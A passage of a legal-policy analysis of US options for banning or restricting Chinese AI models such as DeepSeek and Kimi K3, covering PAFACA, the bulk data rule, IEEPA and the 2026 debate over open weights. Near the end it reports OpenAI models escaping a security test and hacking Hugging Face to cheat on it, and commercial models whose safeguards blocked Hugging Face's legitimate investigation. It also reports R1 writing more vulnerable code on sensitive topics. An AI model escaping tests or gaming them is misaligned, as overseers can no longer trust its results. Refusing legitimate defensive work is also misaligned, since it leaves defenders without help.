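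PAFACA applies the sharing test to the company, which needs to operate only one app that meets it. Once the president designates that company, the ban covers any app it operates. A Tencent chatbot with no sharing features could therefore be banned because Tencent also owns WeChat, while the law might not cover DeepSeek because it has no social network. ByteDance's chatbots need no designation, since PAFACA covers every app the company operates unless a qualifying sale exempts it.

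Finally, the president must determine that the company presents a significant threat to national security. He has to publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report with a classified annex. The report must describe which assets the company would have to sell, and that description would be hard to write for DeepSeek. President Biden had delegated these powers to the attorney general, but Trump revoked the delegation in September 2025. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) confirms that the department still handles enforcement.

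A ban would begin 270 days after the determination. App stores and hosts could face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed the app through them, but the government could not use PAFACA against individual users. The act also does not require internet providers to block websites, so Americans could probably still open DeepSeek's site if the company ran it entirely from servers abroad.

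### The bulk data rule

The Justice Department has a narrower tool, its bulk data rule (28 CFR part 202), which restricts commercial deals that give certain countries, including China, access to Americans' sensitive data. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, according to the department's *Data Security*. It is based on IEEPA and the same 2019 emergency as Commerce's supply-chain rules.

The rule applies automatically to foreign companies with headquarters in China, so DeepSeek is what it calls a "covered person". The Justice Department's *Data Security Program* (2025) gives the amounts that make data "bulk":

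| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The department counts data over the preceding twelve months, including data that has been encrypted or had names removed. The rule covers some government-related data, such as precise locations at listed military sites, in any amount.

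The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered persons (selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal) and deals that give them bulk genomic or similar biological data. Vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means an American company may make them if it follows federal security requirements that prevent the other party from getting usable data. Civil-liberties groups don't oppose every restriction on data going to China. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, generally supported the department's goals and its definition of data brokerage when the rule was still a proposal (CDT 2024).

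Unlike Commerce, the Justice Department wrote IEEPA's two exceptions into its rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal communications* (2025) repeats the statute's exemption for messages that transfer nothing of value. But the eCFR's *Information or informational materials* limits the exemption for informational materials to "expressive material" and excludes technical or functional data and anything not yet "fully created and in existence", the phrase from the Treasury regulation in *Amirnazmi*.

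That narrowing could be challenged, because IEEPA protects "any information" and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. The department can answer that the films, artworks and news wires in the statute's list are all things people make for an audience. This argument is good for a database of blood tests but would be less convincing for chat logs, which contain sentences people wrote to express something.

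Suppose a woman in Ohio asks DeepSeek's free app about the side effects of her antidepressant. She has given health data to a covered person, but the rule does not prohibit this. Because DeepSeek collected the data directly from her, the transfer is not data brokerage under the rule. Even if the department treated her use of the app as a vendor agreement, she has disclosed data about only one person, and the threshold is 10,000. The department adds up transfers only between the same American and the same foreign party, so it would not combine similar disclosures by a million users to reach that threshold. The rule has no exception for consent, so hers is irrelevant, and there is no need to decide whether her chat is a personal communication.

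Suppose an online pharmacy sends 20,000 customers' prescription records to DeepSeek's API and pays for summaries. This is a vendor agreement involving bulk health data, so the rule restricts it. The pharmacy would have to keep DeepSeek from seeing data that DeepSeek could link to identifiable customers, which is difficult because the model has to read the records to summarise them. Removing identifying details might work, but if that made the summaries useless, the restriction would amount to a ban. If the contract also gave the pharmacy a discount for letting DeepSeek keep the records for training, the department might treat that part as data brokerage and prohibit it.

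If the pharmacy had 8,000 customers, it would fall below the health-data threshold. It could also run DeepSeek's model on an American company's servers, because the rule generally does not cover domestic transfers between Americans.

The rule covers Chinese access to American data, so it does not regulate DeepSeek's answers either. Its chatbot example, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), concerns an American company that licenses a chatbot to covered persons who could use it to extract bulk training data. This focus on commercial data makes the rule easier to defend under IEEPA than an app ban, but it leaves out ordinary users, whose privacy is central to the hawks' case.

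### Bills and enacted bans

Congress can avoid IEEPA's exceptions by passing a separate statute, because the exceptions limit only the powers that IEEPA gives the president. PAFACA did to TikTok much of what Trump's 2020 orders had tried to do, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Any such statute must still comply with the First Amendment.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest statute in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China and exports of them to China. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

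Hawley's import ban would also be much harder to defend than PAFACA. The TikTok ruling depended on one company's data collection, whereas the ban would cover Chinese AI that sends no data to China. The government would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the models or the need to deny China revenue, and would have to explain why the ban must cover all Chinese AI.

Bans on government devices raise far fewer constitutional problems, because they cover only the government's own equipment and employees can still use the app on their own phones. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025. In Congress, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would do the same for federal agencies, and the broader No Adversarial AI Act would restrict federal purchases of AI from foreign adversaries. Neither had become law by the end of 2025.

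Congress enacted a narrower ban in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its affiliate High-Flyer. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research. Contractors can still use DeepSeek in unrelated work.

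The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, enacted alongside PAFACA in 2024, bars data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to companies under Chinese control. It covers private communications, which the bulk data rule does not list as a separate category. But it applies only to brokers and exempts transfers that a person requests, so it would not stop the woman in Ohio from using DeepSeek either.

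## Downloadable Chinese models and the dispute of 2026

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had used the act in 2025 to tax imports from almost every trading partner. Six justices held that a power to "regulate … importation" does not include a power to tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

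The ruling helps opponents of a Chinese AI ban less than one might expect, because IEEPA never mentions tariffs but does let the president "prevent or prohibit" imports. The Court contrasted tariffs with the powers the statute lists, which it described as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them. It rejected the government's argument that a power to ban imports must include the lesser power to tax them, saying that the two differ in kind.

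Opponents could still invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. In the tariff case, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule against the tariffs, and Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld them.

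The case may matter more for measures short of a ban. The president can no longer use IEEPA to impose a fee on imported Chinese models. Officials once considered an executive order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Such an order would have to rest on verbs in the statute such as "regulate" or "direct and compel", and neither obviously covers private liability.

### Does Moonshot keep an interest in Kimi K3?

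Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27. The weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Anyone with enough hardware can download the files from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and run the model without contacting Moonshot.

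IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which for a free download is whatever the licence leaves to the developer. K3's licence leaves Moonshot AI quite a lot. A company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence also requires the most popular products to display the name "Kimi K3", but exempts a company's internal use from both conditions.

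An American cloud company selling access to K3 would therefore have a contract with Moonshot, which would give Moonshot a clear interest. A hospital that ran K3 for its own staff would owe Moonshot nothing. In that case, the government would have to rely on whatever rights Moonshot retains as developer and licensor, and it is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. The phrase "any interest" may still be broad enough to cover those rights. The argument is weaker for DeepSeek's R1, whose standard open-source licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

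Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement before selling K3, which also gives the government an indirect way to restrict hosting. If the Treasury put full sanctions on Moonshot, American companies could not sign that agreement. But IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers commercial dealings too, so this approach would fail if model weights count as informational materials.

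### Downloads, American hosts and retrained models

The definitions in Commerce's supply-chain rules are broad enough that the department could easily treat a free download as a transaction, even if the copy came from a server in Virginia.

Hosting a Chinese model in the United States doesn't end its legal connection to China either, because the rules apply based on who designed a technology as well as who supplies it. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Commerce could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, either one developer at a time, as with Kaspersky, or as a category, as with cars. That seems right on jurisdiction, since the Kaspersky order already bound American resellers.

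The risk finding would be harder to make because Moonshot, unlike Kaspersky, has no access to its users' machines. It cannot read prompts sent to an American host's copy of K3, update that copy or switch it off. Commerce would have to show that the file itself is dangerous. It could reuse its argument from the vehicle rule that nobody can fully inspect a neural network, but that is also true of American models, so it would need some evidence about Chinese ones.

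Many companies also change the models they download. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the version of Alibaba's Qwen that it uses, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

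Under the present rules, a retrained Kimi would probably still count as Chinese, because it would contain weights that Moonshot developed and parts of K3's licence expressly extend to derivative works. A model trained only on Kimi's answers would contain none of its weights and would probably fall outside the rules. The rules set no threshold for how much retraining removes the Chinese link, which would make a ban on derivatives hard to enforce.

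### Are weights information or software?

Model weights have one advantage over a chatbot's answers under IEEPA's informational-materials exception. K3's weights existed before anyone downloaded them, and everyone gets the same file, so neither the Treasury's Iran regulation nor the *Amirnazmi* ruling on custom-made material would prevent an importer from relying on the exception. The statute also lists CD-ROMs as an example of informational materials.

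The government would answer that weights are a working part of a machine. Nobody reads them, and with a short program to run them they can write code and operate other software. It could add that if any useful file counted as information, the exception would cover computer viruses. This is a serious argument, but it describes only part of what K3 does. The model also contains knowledge about history, medicine and many other subjects, and in that respect it is closer to an encyclopedia than to antivirus software. The text of the exception doesn't settle which of these functions should determine whether it applies.

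A ban would be legally safer if officials based it on insecure code rather than on the political content of a model's answers. The former State Department official writing in Just Security objects that Chinese models' answers deny the Tiananmen Square massacre even when the models run on American servers. If Commerce gave that as a reason for a ban, it would be treating weights as a carrier of ideas, and Judge Nichols relied on officials' stated goals in deciding the TikTok case.

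Courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court issued any new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were valid. The digital-rights group EFF, which brought one of the 1990s challenges, now argues that export controls on language models threaten the same freedom.

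Both cases concerned code that people write and read. Weights are closer to the machine-readable version of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel declined to hold that all software is expressive. Researchers study and exchange weights, so a court might give them some protection. It would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government can satisfy with good evidence. IEEPA's exception would be the better argument for an importer because it doesn't require a court to weigh the government's interests against the importer's.

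A lawsuit in June 2026 might have tested that argument. On June 12, Commerce ordered the American company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a San Jose company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, claiming among other things that the models are informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

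The court never ruled on the claim. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Legion then dropped the case, according to a summary by its lawyers, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

A ruling might not have helped importers much, because Commerce had relied on export-control law, which lacks IEEPA's exception. But the export regulations exempt widely published software. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded, also exempted open-weight models from its limits on exporting weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Importers could cite both exemptions as signs that regulators treat published weights much like other published material,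 but neither determines what IEEPA means.

### Copies already downloaded

No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Commerce could make Hugging Face take K3 down, but foreign sites could keep sharing it. Sherman (2026) explains in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* that Commerce's rules also apply mainly to future transactions. The rules do cover continued "use", so Commerce could try to forbid Americans from running old copies, but it chose not to impose such a ban on Kaspersky's customers.

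Enforcement would be easier for K3 than for small models, because few people own hardware that can run it. Most Americans would need a cloud host, and the big hosts are visible companies that would obey an order. A hosting ban could therefore greatly reduce American use of K3 while barely affecting models that run on a laptop. A company that had already downloaded K3 could keep using it privately, but it might lose lawful access to later versions.

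### The arguments over open weights

The hawks' main complaint in 2026 was distillation. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences cannot stop this, because the companies replace banned accounts within hours. It proposes adding the three companies to the Entity List, then declaring a new IEEPA emergency over distillation, then imposing full sanctions if the companies persist.

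In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. This accusation is doubtful. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, given the timing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter Moonshot, also wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Moonshot denies the accusation. China's commerce ministry also denies it and says that companies in both countries practise distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

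Distillation is also an awkward basis for a supply-chain ban. It hurts the company whose model a rival has copied, whereas Commerce has to find that using the product endangers national security or Americans' safety. A separate IEEPA emergency would fit better. The second Just Security article calls it an abuse to use security powers to enforce one company's intellectual property, and says Anthropic should instead go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. That might not work, since it is unclear whether a model's answers qualify as trade secrets. The Atlantic Council recommends prosecuting the use of fraudulent accounts, which seems the most direct remedy, though defendants in China would be hard to bring to court.

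Evidence of hidden flaws is more useful to Commerce. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on topics sensitive to the Communist Party. This is worrying for any company that uses the model to program, but it does not prove sabotage, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might accidentally damage its other work. Commerce would also have to repeat the test on K3, because the finding is about R1.

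Weak safeguards are a problem with open-weight models generally. DeepSeek's models did badly in US government tests, but Uren points out that people can quickly strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. Banning K3 in the United States would not keep criminals elsewhere from using it. For now, K3's hacking ability is limited. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that American and British government testers found it significantly below other leading models.

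An incident in July gave opponents of a ban their best example. OpenAI models escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish its requests from an attacker's. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, and no sensitive data left Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that those models must be Chinese, since Meta and Nvidia also publish weights.

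In the longer term, the hawks fear dependence on Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the models to Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. Sharma concedes that users can keep downloaded weights forever and that switching to an American model is still fairly easy, but she warns that companies could build so many tools around Chinese models that they come to need each new release. She also doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

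American companies mostly opposed restrictions. On July 22, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned in a letter that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors would still have access to the cheaper models. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued that open weights strengthen competition and may improve safety. These companies have commercial interests, since startups want cheap models and Nvidia sells chips to run them, but a ban would still raise startups' costs.

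David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, blamed the "leading closed labs", which he said wanted the government to eliminate open-source competition. His claim was too sweeping, since Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google later joined an industry letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights and favoured safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Sacks had also criticised DeepSeek, saying in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" it had distilled OpenAI's models.

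Both sides would use testing. The Just Security article against a ban would let any model onto the American market once it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The former State Department official would use test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models in particular. Under either plan, published results would help Commerce in court, because it could cite findings about a specific product rather than general suspicion of China.

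### What the government did

In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Officials also considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List and having the National Security Agency warn companies about them. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans, Axios reported.

Trade policy then held back the supply-chain programme. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in October 2025, leadership told the programme's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The administration shelved planned restrictions on TP-Link routers, Chinese data-centre equipment and Chinese electric trucks and buses. In January 2026 it pushed out two senior officials from the programme's office, including its head. Commerce may have the power to restrict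 Kimi K3, but it had chosen not to restrict much more conventional products.

The release of K3 revived the threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". But according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the White House's new framework for testing advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves open models alone once they are released.

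The Entity List would be an odd way to keep Chinese models out, because it restricts what people may send to a listed company, and an American who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing that the list restricts. Axios reported that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but that is true only if companies stop using the models out of fear. Commerce listed Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Hugging Face was still able to use its model in July 2026. A listing could make Moonshot's next model harder to build by denying the company American chips and technology, but it would not make the current one illegal to run.

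By November 20, 2026, the administration had neither listed Moonshot nor restricted its models. AsiaOne reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the idea. The former State Department official in Just Security had already called such labels meaningless without public test results. The government might have to label its own services too, since one federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.
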